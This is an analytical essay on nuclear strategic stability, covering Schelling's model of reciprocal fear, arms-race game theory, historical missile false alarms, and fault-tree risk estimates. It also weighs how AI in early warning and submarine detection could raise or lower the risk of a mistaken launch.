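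Two states close to the limit can look stable and still be fragile. Suppose a scare adds one percentage point to what Aran would accept in any case. If both slopes are 0.5, Aran's B rises by 1.3 points in total and Belmark's by 0.7. If both are 0.9, they rise by 5.3 and 4.7 points.

Drawing each side's reaction as a straight line is a simplification, because the slope would probably change with the level of danger. Curved reactions can balance at more than one level, and Schelling notes that starting conditions and shocks would then decide which one the two sides reach. A scare could therefore move them from a calm balance to a dangerous one, and they might stay there after the cause of the scare had gone.

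Even a stable balance leaves both sides worse off than they need to be. If the sides are identical and neither would attack deliberately, peace is worth (1 − B)² to each, which is 0.98 when B is 1 per cent for both but only 0.81 when it is 10 per cent. Schelling found that two such sides would do best with no warning systems, provided that a surprise attack is worth less than peace (h below 1). If it were worth more, they would need some warning to deter an attack. With h at 1.5, for instance, each system would have to detect more than a third of attacks.

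He thought any deal of this kind would be hard to verify, because inspectors can count radars but cannot see how much evidence a commander will demand in an emergency.

### A model from Keynesian economics

The mathematics of this second model came from economics. Schelling trained as a Keynesian macroeconomic modeller in the late 1940s and published a book on the algebra of national income in 1951. In John Maynard Keynes's theory, one person's spending is another's income. If people spend 80 cents of every extra dollar they receive, an extra dollar of investment eventually raises total income by 1/(1 − 0.8), or five dollars. Income stops rising only if people spend less than all of each extra dollar. Replacing extra spending with extra fear gives the formula 0.01/(1 − s).

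Schelling had drawn such economic models as pairs of crossing curves, whose slopes determine whether the crossing point is stable. In 1958 he applied the same test to Aran and Belmark's problem. Halfway through his paper, which is famous as a work of game theory, he replaced the game with a system in which each side adjusts to the other's current behaviour, as shoppers adjust to prices.

*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, credits the historian Benjamin Wilson with showing that early strategists brought different meanings of "stability" from their own disciplines. The meaning taken from economics is harder to apply to strategy for lack of data. Economists can use decades of records on millions of households to estimate how much of any extra income people spend. Strategists have no comparable records of how far one state's alert raises another's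 readiness to fire, so they can't estimate the size of that effect, though they can work out what would follow from any given size.

The essay also argues that Schelling and his colleagues based their ideas about surprise attacks and arms races on a simplistic reading of history. Although this does not affect the algebra, it is a fair reason to doubt that the cycle has caused many wars.

### Why preset rules fit the second model

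In the compounding version, each side treats the current danger from the other as fixed and adjusts to it without considering how the other will respond. Schelling calls this parametric behaviour. A thoughtful leader might stop adjusting after noticing that the two sides were only frightening each other.

A preset rule has no such ability. Suppose Aran's software follows Belmark's alert level, and each time Belmark raises it, the confidence the software requires before launching falls, from 99 per cent to 95 and then to 90. This rule has a reaction slope, whether or not anyone has calculated it. If Belmark has a similar rule, Schelling's equations describe the two systems more closely than they described two cabinets of ministers. This is an inference from his model, since he wrote about thresholds that people would choose. The equations would fit less well if designers had trained a system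 to predict the other side's response, because that system would be closer to the calculating player of the first model.

As in a cycle of strikes, automation would leave people less time to intervene. With slopes of 0.9, 20 adjustments raise each side's B to almost 9 per cent. These would take nearly three weeks if staffs reviewed their alert level once a day, but 20 minutes if software updated it every minute.

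The speed matters less than it appears to if the danger passes quickly. Schelling notes that B should be a chance per unit of time, although his model fixes the period for simplicity. If B is 9 per cent over a month, the danger is smaller when both sides return to normal within a day. The worst combination would be rules that raise the alert automatically but need a general's signature to lower it.

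### When better warning makes matters worse

Armed forces are building AI into their warning and decision support. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, cites the American Maven Smart System as an example, which combines data from many sensors and tracks objects. According to RSIS, the prevailing assumption is that earlier warning and better decision support strengthen strategic control.

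Schelling argued that a better warning system does not always make relations between two states more stable. Its owner could use the improvement to catch the same share of attacks with fewer false alarms, but may use it to catch more attacks instead.

In the earlier example, when Belmark's chance of attacking is 5 per cent, Aran prefers the strict setting, with a B of 0.5 per cent. Suppose that new software cuts false alarms at every setting, so that B falls to 0.4 per cent on strict and from 2 to 0.9 per cent on medium. Aran now prefers the medium setting, which catches 90 per cent of attacks instead of 60 with few extra false alarms. Aran's average payoff rises slightly, from 0.936 to 0.939. But its B rises from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent, so the better software almost doubles the chance that Aran attacks Belmark by mistake.

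Better warning on the other side can have the opposite effect. If Belmark's system is good, a mistaken attack by Aran is unlikely to surprise Belmark, so Aran gains less from it and has more reason to avoid false alarms. If Belmark catches 90 per cent of attacks, Aran keeps its strict threshold until Belmark's chance of attacking reaches 8.7 per cent. If Belmark catches only 40 per cent, Aran loosens the threshold at 6.5 per cent.

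When Belmark loosens its threshold, it becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives Aran a reason to loosen its own threshold. But Belmark also becomes harder to surprise, which gives Aran a reason to tighten it. Schelling found that the second effect can be stronger, in which case Aran's reaction slope is negative and its response dampens the cycle. He concluded that, as with the padlocks, the richer of two enemies might sensibly pay to improve the other's warning system.

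### How a rare hostile government can make an arms race certain

Schelling's rational players avoid compounding each other's fears partly because they know each other's payoffs exactly, which governments rarely do. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) dropped this assumption and proved that fear can then spread even between perfectly rational players.

In their model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that refrains while the other builds loses d. Building costs c but brings a small gain, µ, if the other side does not build. Each government knows its own cost but not the other's, because the cost includes private matters, such as what else its leader wanted to do with the money.

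A government whose cost of building is below µ builds whatever it expects the other side to do. Such hostile governments can be arbitrarily rare. Every other government would prefer that neither side build, but would build if it were sure the other would.

Suppose that a government expects the other to build with probability p. Building gives it (1 − p)µ − c on average, and refraining gives it −pd. It therefore builds if:

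c < (1 − p)µ + pd

Suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, µ is 0.01 and d is 2. Then 1 per cent of possible governments are hostile, so every government knows there is at least a 1 per cent chance that the other is hostile. At that probability, a government does better by building if its own cost is below 0.0299, so about 3 per cent of possible governments would build.

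Every government can work this out too, and if the other side has a 3 per cent chance of building, then building is worthwhile for any government whose cost is below about 0.07. With each step of this reasoning, the share of governments that build rises, from 1 per cent to 3, 7, 15, 31, 62 and finally 100. Both governments are therefore certain to build, although each is 99 per cent sure that the other would prefer not to.

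Baliga and Sjöström call the general requirement the multiplier condition. It holds if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of possible governments with costs below c. The race is then certain for any µ above zero. The condition means that there are enough governments at every level of reluctance for each group that builds to frighten the next one into building.

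The chain can stop if governments that can build cheaply are rare enough. Suppose F(c) is c² instead of c, and µ is 0.1, so hostile governments still make up 1 per cent. The share that builds then grows only to about 1.8 per cent. A race is still possible, because two governments that both expect one will build, but it is no longer the only outcome.

The process therefore depends on how many governments might be slightly less than hostile, which outsiders can hardly measure. Baliga and Sjöström cite the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the rivalry between India and Pakistan as cases that seem to fit. These cases make the process believable, but they can't show how often real governments meet the condition.

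The chain also depends on each government being unsure of the other's cost of arming. If everyone knows one government's cost, a race is no longer certain. Talking can also help, even when no one can enforce a promise. Baliga and Sjöström add a stage in which each government announces "hawk" or "dove", and show that if hostile governments are rare enough, this can cut the chance of a race from certainty to almost zero.

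Communication works indirectly, because a government can lie. The most reluctant governments say "dove" and mean it, while the toughest say "dove" in order to arm against an unprepared opponent. Fairly tough governments, which mainly want to match whatever the other does, say "hawk". If both governments say "hawk", neither arms, since each has revealed that it is not one of the toughest. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", they trust each other, usually correctly, because the toughest are so rare. Fear would otherwise spread from the toughest governments to the reluctant ones through the fairly tough ones. It cannot spread this way among governments that say "dove", because the fairly tough ones are no longer in that group.

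Baliga and Sjöström caution that talk offers no such remedy if the problem is a faulty warning system. Reassuring an opponent about intentions doesn't make a sensor more accurate. They also limit how far their model applies to first strikes. If the advantage of striking first is large, a government may want to attack even when it expects peace, and the problem becomes how to deter it.

### Misread moves

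In the arms race model, each government is unsure what kind of opponent it faces. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) call this mistrust, which they define as uncertainty about an opponent's preferences or capabilities. They distinguish it from misperception, which is an imperfect view of what the opponent has done, and misunderstanding, which is uncertainty about what the opponent has seen or how much it trusts you.

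In this model, one side moves first and the other responds to a signal that sometimes shows a peaceful move as hostile. Schelling's payoffs are a special case of the model's, so the same limit of 1 − h applies. Suppose Belmark thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Aran is the kind of state that always attacks, and Belmark's sensors misread one peaceful move in ten as an attack. When the sensors report an attack, there is a 34 per cent chance that it is real, because most reports come from misread peaceful moves.

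With h at 0.5, Belmark's limit is 50 per cent, so it holds back. With h at 0.7, the limit falls to 30 per cent, and Belmark attacks. The sensors are no worse than before, but the larger first-strike advantage makes their mistakes more likely to cause an attack. The chance that a peaceful move by Aran leads Belmark to attack rises from 5 per cent to 14.5 per cent.

Misunderstanding makes the problem worse when the two sides meet repeatedly. If Belmark misreads a peaceful move by Aran and responds with a hostile one, Aran may not know about the misreading. Aran then sees the hostility as unprovoked, while Belmark believes it was only responding. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that a single misperception can lead to a long period of conflict, permanent conflict, or bouts of conflict separated by long spells of peace.

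In an earlier model where the two sides meet only once, the political scientist Andrew Kydd found that conflicts between states that both want security should be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that when the two sides meet repeatedly, such conflicts can remain quite likely even as the chance of misreading any one move shrinks towards zero.

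## False alarms during a crisis

A false alarm could start a cycle of strikes if one side launched in response to an attack that wasn't happening and the other retaliated. Warning systems have raised false alarms since at least 1960. Most were harmless because staff dismissed them quickly, so the danger in a crisis depends on how often an alarm would remain unresolved until leaders had to decide whether to launch.

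### Four alarms and what stopped them

On 9 November 1979, screens at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. One of the posts was the headquarters of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that runs the warning system. At least ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars within minutes, found no missiles and cancelled the alert.

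The attack was a simulation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that test software reached the live display in a way that NORAD could not reproduce, which differs from the usual story that someone loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that US-Soviet tensions were low at the time, which made officers sceptical from the start.

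On 3 June 1980, a computer chip worth less than 50 cents began putting 2s into a message that normally reported zero missiles. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the incident in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2:25 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. By 2:27 the command had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD reported a minute later that no sensor had detected anything. Officers still raised the alarm to a higher level at 2:49 and didn't close it until 2:57, by which time a real missile from Russia would have landed.

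Raw sensor data again showed that the alarm was false, and the disagreement between the command posts' displays was further evidence. The fault returned three days later. A White House memorandum, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that some bomber crews started their engines a second time.

On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused a new Soviet satellite system to report five missiles launched from the United States. Horowitz and colleagues note that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds of a real attack at about even, but he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. Even if he had reported the attack as real, the several levels of command above him might have stopped the alarm.

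The last of the four false alarms came on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like an American submarine-launched missile. They saw within minutes that it was heading away from Russia, and Russian satellites watching the American missile fields showed no wider attack.

President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. But Podvig told Russia Matters, for *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin, and that officials may have staged the briefcase scene a day later. Podvig rated the danger at 3 out of 10.

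A rule that required raw data from both satellites and radars would have stopped all four alarms. The cases therefore support checking a second sensor at least as much as they support relying on human judgement. But the check has gaps. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a report for RAND, points out that the 1980 fault arose in the equipment that passed on the sensors' findings. Some real launches, such as a long-range missile with a conventional warhead, could also look like a nuclear attack to both satellites and radars. And a government that expects war may stop waiting for the second sensor.

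### Alarms that outlast the decision time

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the steps from alarm to launch in *Accidental Nuclear War*. They concluded that leaders in a major crisis would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from an attack unless they adopted launch on warning, and they saw evidence that both superpowers expected to adopt it. They estimated from NORAD's data that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. This estimate doesn't include the chance that leaders would act on the alarm, or that a crisis would happen.

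Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built on this work. They treat false alarms as a Poisson process, which means that alarms arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. They also assume that the time staff need to dismiss an alarm follows an exponential distribution with mean y. If leaders have a decision time of w, the chance that an alarm is still open when it runs out is:

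exp(−w/y)

If staff take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve an alarm, about 37 per cent of alarms are still open after 3.5 minutes, 14 per cent after 7 minutes and 5 per cent after 10.5 minutes.

Suppose each side in a 30-day crisis has alarms at a rate of 149 a year, the median of the yearly American totals from 1977 to 1983. That gives about 12 alarms per side, or 24.5 for both. If decision time is five times the mean resolution time, 0.67 per cent of alarms are still unresolved when decision time runs out, so the expected number of unresolved alarms is 24.5 × 0.0067, or about 0.165. The chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.165), or about 15 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other ratios of decision time to mean resolution time.

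| Decision time divided by mean resolution time | Decision time if the mean is 3.5 minutes | Alarms that outlast it | Chance of at least one in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 minutes | 14% | 96% |
| 3 | 10.5 minutes | 5% | 70% |
| 4 | 14 minutes | 1.8% | 36% |
| 5 | 17.5 minutes | 0.67% | 15% |
| 6 | 21 minutes | 0.25% | 6% |

Wallace and colleagues' estimate of one crisis in two would correspond to a ratio of about 3.6 here. Small changes in decision time have a large effect on the chance. At a ratio of 3, halving the number of alarms would cut it from 70 to 46 per cent, while an extra 3.5 minutes of decision time would cut it to 36 per cent.

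The time leaders have to decide depends mainly on where the missiles seem to be coming from. The table below gives the most likely decision times from the paper's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), which takes them from Wallace and colleagues. The last column applies the formula with a mean resolution time of 3.5 minutes.

| Country that receives the alarm | Apparent attack | Minutes under launch under attack | Minutes under launch on warning | Alarms that outlast launch on warning |
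|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Land-based missiles | 15.25 | 20.25 | 0.3% |
| Russia | Land-based missiles | 11 | 16 | 1% |
| United States | Submarine missiles | 0 | 3.25 | 40% |
| Russia | Submarine missiles | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Launch on warning gives leaders more time because the time to decide is counted from the first sensor's report. Against an attack from submarines close to the coast, neither posture leaves Russia any time, so almost any alarm about such an attack would still be unresolved when leaders had to decide.

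### From alarms to a yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree to estimate the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch in the mistaken belief that it was under attack. A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to trace how smaller failures combine into a disaster. The model multiplies the probabilities of events that must all occur and adds the rates of events when any one of them is enough.

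The tree follows the American procedure. A signal from one type of sensor leads to a missile display conference, a routine call between command posts. If a second type of sensor confirms the signal, officers call a threat assessment conference. The most serious alarms lead to a missile attack conference, in which the president decides whether to launch. A false alarm in a calm period must pass through all these stages to cause a war.

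NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, when intelligence already suggests that war is near, a warning from one type of sensor can therefore be enough. NORAD was also prepared to count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, much as Belmark's leaders did when their radar went silent. This is why, in the model, both countries require two types of sensor to confirm an attack in normal times but shift to launch on warning in a crisis. They then treat an alarm from one sensor as seriously as a confirmed one if staff can't dismiss it in time.

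The inputs are rough. The most likely value for the yearly chance of a crisis is 2 per cent, because the Cuban missile crisis was the only one in 50 years, and the range is 0 to 6 per cent. The assumed length of a crisis is 13 to 30 days. The number of low-level alarms is one of the seven yearly totals from 1977 to 1983, which ranged from 43 to 255. There were two threat assessment conferences in each of three of those years and none in the other four.

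Some of the events in the tree have never happened. For these, Barrett and colleagues use a standard Bayesian formula that starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n occasions when the event could have happened but did not, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). They found no case of a leader considering a launch over a false alarm during a crisis, so they put the average chance that a leader would launch at 1/2. For calm periods, they count the Norwegian rocket as one case, which gives 1/3.

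The model ran 10,000 times with inputs drawn from these ranges.

| Assumption | Median yearly probability | Mean | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or in a crisis | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.0002 to 0.07 |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

A yearly probability of 0.009 gives about a 36 per cent chance of war over 50 years, and 0.003 gives about 14 per cent. Crises account for roughly half of the mean risk in the first row, though the inputs imply an average of only about 14 hours of crisis a year.

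The intervals are so wide partly because the exponential formula magnifies small uncertainties. Barrett and colleagues allow the mean resolution time to range from one to six minutes. If the mean is one minute, about one alarm in nine million would outlast a 16-minute decision time; if it is six minutes, about one in 14 would. More computing can't narrow that gap without better data on how quickly staff dismiss alarms.

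### Moving submarines back and lowering alert levels

Barrett and colleagues tested two ways of reducing the risk. In the first, the countries keep their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts that submarine-launched missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. Each side would have as many false alarms, but more time to dismiss those that looked like submarine launches. In the second, which Podvig had proposed, each country takes its forces off high alert part of the time without revealing when. The model assumes that a country would not launch in response to a false alarm while its forces were off high alert.

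| Measure | Median if leaders might launch in calm periods | Median if leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| One country moves its submarines back | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Both countries move them back | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Both countries lower it half the time | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Moving submarines farther away works better in the model, especially in a crisis, where moving both fleets cuts the median risk by nine-tenths. But the other side gains decision time only if it believes the submarines are far away, which is hard to prove because the country that owns them wants to keep their positions secret. A state could also exploit the agreement by sending submarines back for a surprise attack.

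Part-time lower alert only works if it is secret, since an enemy who knew when the forces were off alert could attack then. If one side learned to detect the other's alert level first, the measure would make a first strike more tempting. The figures for crises also look too favourable, because the model assumes that forces are off alert half the time even then, whereas a government that feared attack would probably restore full alert at once. The measure would do most good in calm periods. If both countries kept their forces off alert throughout those periods, the median would fall to 0.003, the same as in the crisis-only case.

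### How much the estimates can bear

The alarm data are more than 40 years old. NORAD stopped releasing figures in the mid-1980s, and sensors and procedures have changed since. Even the old counts are hard to interpret. Podvig cites a Senate report that gives 1,500 to 2,000 missile display conferences a year in 1979 and 1980. Officers judged fewer than 100 a year potentially threatening, and the totals that Barrett and colleagues use probably cover only those. The Senate report also mentions two or three computer or communication failures a year. NORAD did not record these failures before June 1980, when one of them caused false alarms.

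After each incident, officials fixed the fault that had caused it. They built a separate site for testing software after the 1979 alarm and added new message formats and error checks after the 1980 alarms, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a GAO audit for Congress. Forden observes that the test site did not prevent the next alarm, which had a different cause. A falling number of known faults is therefore weak evidence that new faults will be rare.

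The exponential distribution of alarm durations is also untested, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. With a mean of 3.5 minutes, only about one alarm in 9,000 should last at least 32 minutes, yet the alarm of 3 June 1980 did. If that alarm is counted as ending when NORAD assessed the data as false, after 15 minutes, the figure is one in 73. One case can't settle whether the distribution fits, but if confusing alarms last much longer than it implies, extra decision time would help less than the model predicts.

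The Bayesian formula counts the 1995 rocket as an occasion when a leader considered launching and held back, which lowers the estimated chance of a launch in calm periods from 1/2 to 1/3. If Podvig is right that the alarm never reached Yeltsin, the estimate should return to 1/2, so the estimated danger oddly rises because the incident was less serious. These probabilities are placeholders for what we don't know, not findings about how leaders behave.

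No country has launched a nuclear weapon over a false alarm, but this record is weak evidence of how large the risk is. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without a launch would reject only estimates above 8 per cent a year. A pair of countries with a yearly risk of 0.9 per cent would have a 72 per cent chance of going 37 years without a launch, and a pair with a yearly risk of 2 per cent would have a 47 per cent chance.

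The assumption that the two sides' alarms are independent is the most doubtful one for automated forces. After the 1980 incidents, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether a false alert could start a "chain reaction" in which Soviet officers saw American forces preparing and raised their own alert. The National Security Archive reports that one official would not rule it out and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

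In the 30-day crisis with a ratio of 5, each side has about an 8 per cent chance of an unresolved alarm. If these chances are independent, both sides have one in only 0.6 per cent of crises. If instead an unresolved alarm on one side leads it to take steps that cause one on the other side half the time, the chance that both sides have one rises to about 8 per cent, while the chance of at least one alarm is still 15 per cent. Independence therefore has little effect on how often an alarm could start a cycle, but it greatly affects what happens next, because the second side's alarm would be a response to real preparations and checking the sensors would not resolve it.

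### When a rule replaces the leader

All these estimates assume that a leader facing an unresolved alarm may still decide to wait. A rule of launching whenever an alarm passes a preset test removes that possibility. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, such a rule would raise the average chance of launch at the last step from 1/2 to 1 in a crisis and from 1/3 to 1 in calm periods. Crises and calm periods contribute about equally to the mean yearly risk, which would rise from 0.02 to roughly 0.05.

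The real increase could be much larger, because the 1/2 reflects a lack of evidence. If leaders in a crisis would launch over only one false alarm in 100, the rule would make a mistaken launch in a crisis 100 times as likely.

Waiting is valuable because more evidence may arrive. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models an intelligence analyst's choice when an attack seems to be developing. In each period the analyst updates the probability of an attack and either raises the alert or waits for another signal, weighing the harm of a false alert against that of a late one. The absence of signals can also be evidence. Applying the model to Pearl Harbor, the paper finds that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which American analysts misread. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the informative silence was that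 satellites and radars detected no attack.

Software could make the same calculation, but its designers would have to decide in advance how much worse it is to miss an attack than to start a war, and which evidence is relevant. Petrov doubted the alarm because five missiles were too few for a real attack. Programmers could easily include that rule, but only if they had already imagined the case.

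A rule can also be more cautious than a frightened government. Suppose Aran's software requires raw data from both satellites and radars before launching, and nobody can loosen the requirement in a crisis. An alarm from a single sensor could never cause a launch, however nervous Aran's generals became. But a two-sensor rule leaves no time to respond to missiles from nearby submarines. The states most likely to automate are those that doubt their forces would survive an attack, and they have the most reason to reject such a rule.

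### AI in early warning

Most current work on AI in early warning concerns the information people see before they decide. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes existing American systems that detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, with people interpreting the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it was likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

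There is a good case for using software to identify false alarms. It could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor before its readings reach a commander. Technical failures of this sort caused several past alarms. Horowitz and colleagues add that better information could reassure leaders that no attack is coming, and that automating routine steps could give them more time to think.

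The worked example suggests that a tool that explains alarms quickly would be more useful than one that only prevents some of them. With 10.5 minutes to decide and a mean resolution time of 3.5 minutes, the chance of an unresolved alarm in a 30-day crisis was 70 per cent. If AI halved the time needed to dismiss an alarm, the chance would fall to 6 per cent. If it halved the number of alarms instead, the chance would still be 46 per cent. However, as in Schelling's warning model, an owner may use better equipment to react to weaker signals, which would reduce the benefit.

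AI could also make alarms harder to dismiss. In 1980, Strategic Air Command could ask NORAD whether the sensors had detected anything. Podvig asks what would have happened if the false numbers had come from a sophisticated AI system's assessment. A call to NORAD might not have helped if its staff did not know how the system had reached its conclusion. With a decision time of 17.5 minutes, if such confusion raised the mean resolution time from 3.5 to 5.25 minutes, the chance of an unresolved alarm would rise from 15 to 58 per cent.

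Training data is another problem, because armed forces have many recordings of missile tests but none of a real nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a machine-learning system could at best detect unusual behaviour by an adversary. This would reveal little about the adversary's intentions, because a state preparing to strike first may look just like one preparing to launch if attacked. Unfamiliar inputs are most likely in a crisis, when forces move in ways they never do in peacetime. An enemy may also feed the system false data. The lack of examples matters less for narrow tasks such as recognising a rocket plume, for which test launches are a reasonable guide.

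In an early attempt at automated strategic warning, the KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and alert the Soviet leadership when a pre-emptive strike became necessary. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that fitted their leaders' belief that the United States was seeking the ability to win with a first strike. The program's results, based on this bad data, then strengthened that belief. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the leaders, many of them engineers by training, may have found the program's numbers more convincing than other evidence.

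Automation bias is trusting a machine over better evidence. In flight-simulator experiments that Horowitz and colleagues cite, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid missed problems it didn't point out. They also followed its advice when their training suggested that the aircraft was in danger. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 made a similar mistake. A more accurate system might make the bias worse, since people have fewer chances to learn that it can be wrong.

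Operators can also trust a warning system too little. Other experiments found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing each make a mistake. Frequent false alarms could therefore lead operators to ignore a real warning. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry less about false alarms than about missing an attack that would disarm them, and that China is investing in AI decision support partly to avoid missing one.

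Agahi argues that AI may be good at recognising a launch but still lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat. She points to the 2026 war against Iran, in which the US military used AI to help identify targets and a strike on a school in Minab killed at least 123 children. How far AI was to blame for the strike is disputed, and choosing targets is a different task from warning of an attack. The case is better evidence of how armed forces use AI under time pressure than of how a warning system would fail.

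The wording on a screen can strengthen or weaken automation bias. In 1983 Petrov's display flashed "launch" and "missile strike" in red, although the satellite had detected only light. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that "flash" would have been a more accurate label. It would have left the interpretation to Petrov, but this would have taken up some of the few minutes he had.

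## When striking first looks better than waiting

A state that can retaliate whatever happens can wait to check an alarm more easily than one that could lose its forces within the hour. In Schelling's model, the first-strike advantage was 2h, and he assumed a value for h. For real forces, strategists have to estimate the advantage from the number of weapons that would survive an attack.

### What would survive a first strike

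Suppose Aran has 400 missiles in silos, each carrying three warheads. Belmark aims two warheads at every silo, and each has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, and the probability of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. About 16 missiles survive, with 48 warheads between them.

Aran also has four submarines at sea with 80 warheads on each, and Belmark has a 0.5 chance of finding and sinking any one of them. On average, Aran loses two submarines and keeps 208 warheads in all. The average is the same whether Belmark hunts each submarine separately or relies on one new method that works against all of them or none, but Aran is much more likely to lose all four if Belmark relies on the single method.

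| How Belmark finds submarines | Average number lost | Chance that Aran loses all four | Chance that Aran loses none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent searches | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| One breakthrough, all or nothing | 2 | 50% | 50% |

Aran can protect itself by building more submarines if Belmark's searches for them are independent. With eight, the chance of losing them all falls to 0.4 per cent. But if a single breakthrough would expose every submarine, eight are no safer than four, and Aran would do better to add a different kind of force, such as missiles on trucks. If Belmark has a 50 per cent chance of finding all the trucks by an unrelated method, the chance that Aran loses both forces is 25 per cent. It rises back to 50 per cent if Belmark uses one AI system that finds either both forces or neither.

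The breakthrough is as likely to find none of Aran's submarines as to find them all, and those odds are a poor basis for starting a nuclear war. But Belmark might be able to learn in advance whether it works by secretly following the submarines for a year. If it did, Belmark would know that it could sink them all, and Aran might have no idea. Belmark could not get this assurance from past success if each search were independent of the others.

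Correlation can also work against the attacker. The figure of 16 surviving missiles assumes that Belmark's warheads fail independently, but no state has tested an attack on this scale. If 0.8 were instead the chance that a whole class of missile worked as designed, a second warhead from the same class would add nothing, and there would be a 20 per cent chance that all 400 silos survived.

### RAND's measure of first-strike stability

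In the late 1980s Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, and colleagues at RAND turned this kind of arithmetic into a measure that compares what a side would lose by striking first with what it would lose by being struck first. RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, which Kent and David Thaler published in 1989, defines stability as a condition in which neither superpower believes that the other has a motive to strike.

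Suppose Aran and Belmark both have the forces described above. The side that strikes first uses 800 warheads on the other's silos, leaving 720 for the other's cities. The other side then retaliates with everything that survived. In this invented example, W warheads destroy a share of a country's cities equal to 1 − e^(−W/300), so each extra warhead does less damage than the one before. Each side's ratio is its cost of going first divided by its cost of going second, and the index for the pair is the product of the two ratios. A lower index means a stronger temptation to strike first.

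| Forces on each side | Cities lost by striking first | Cities lost by waiting until the enemy strikes | Ratio | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 silos, three warheads per missile, four hidden submarines | 71% | 91% | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Half as many silos and submarines | 46% | 70% | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 400 silos, one warhead per missile, four hidden submarines | 74% | 66% | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| 400 silos, three warheads per missile, all submarines found | 15% | 91% | 0.16 | 0.03 |

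If a side loses nothing by waiting when no attack comes, striking first reduces its expected losses only when it believes the chance of an attack is higher than the ratio. For Aran's leaders, that threshold is 78 per cent if Belmark's submarines are hidden and 16 per cent if they are exposed.

Halving both arsenals makes the example less stable, because the same proportion survives but fewer warheads are left to retaliate. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) reached a similar conclusion about the superpowers. It found no undue instability in the forces of the time, but warned that cuts alone might increase instability, since the types of weapon and how a state bases them matter more than the total. In the third row, for example, each missile carries one warhead and the attacker can aim only one at each silo, so it uses 400 warheads to destroy 320 and ends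 up worse off than if it had waited.

A weakness of this measure is that a ratio doesn't show the size of the losses. The incentive to attack is strongest in the last row, yet the attacker still loses 15 per cent of its cities. Few leaders would accept that loss unless they were convinced that something much worse was coming.

### Can AI find submarines?

Submarines make the largest difference in the example and are also the most secure part of the American arsenal. David Stupples, an engineering professor, argues that AI is making the ocean transparent, and expects it to be so by the mid-2030s. The worry predates the current AI boom: 3Ai's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020) presented work by an Australian group which warned that the problem of hiding missile submarines from new sensors "may be insuperable".

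China has the most ambitious known plan. In *China’s Undersea Strategy*, Michael Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission about a proposed "Transparent Ocean" network that would use AI to combine readings from sensors between the seabed and space. According to Asia Times, Chinese articles claim that such a system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Even if that were true, there would be a 19 per cent chance that at least one of four submarines survived, assuming each one's fate was independent of the others'.

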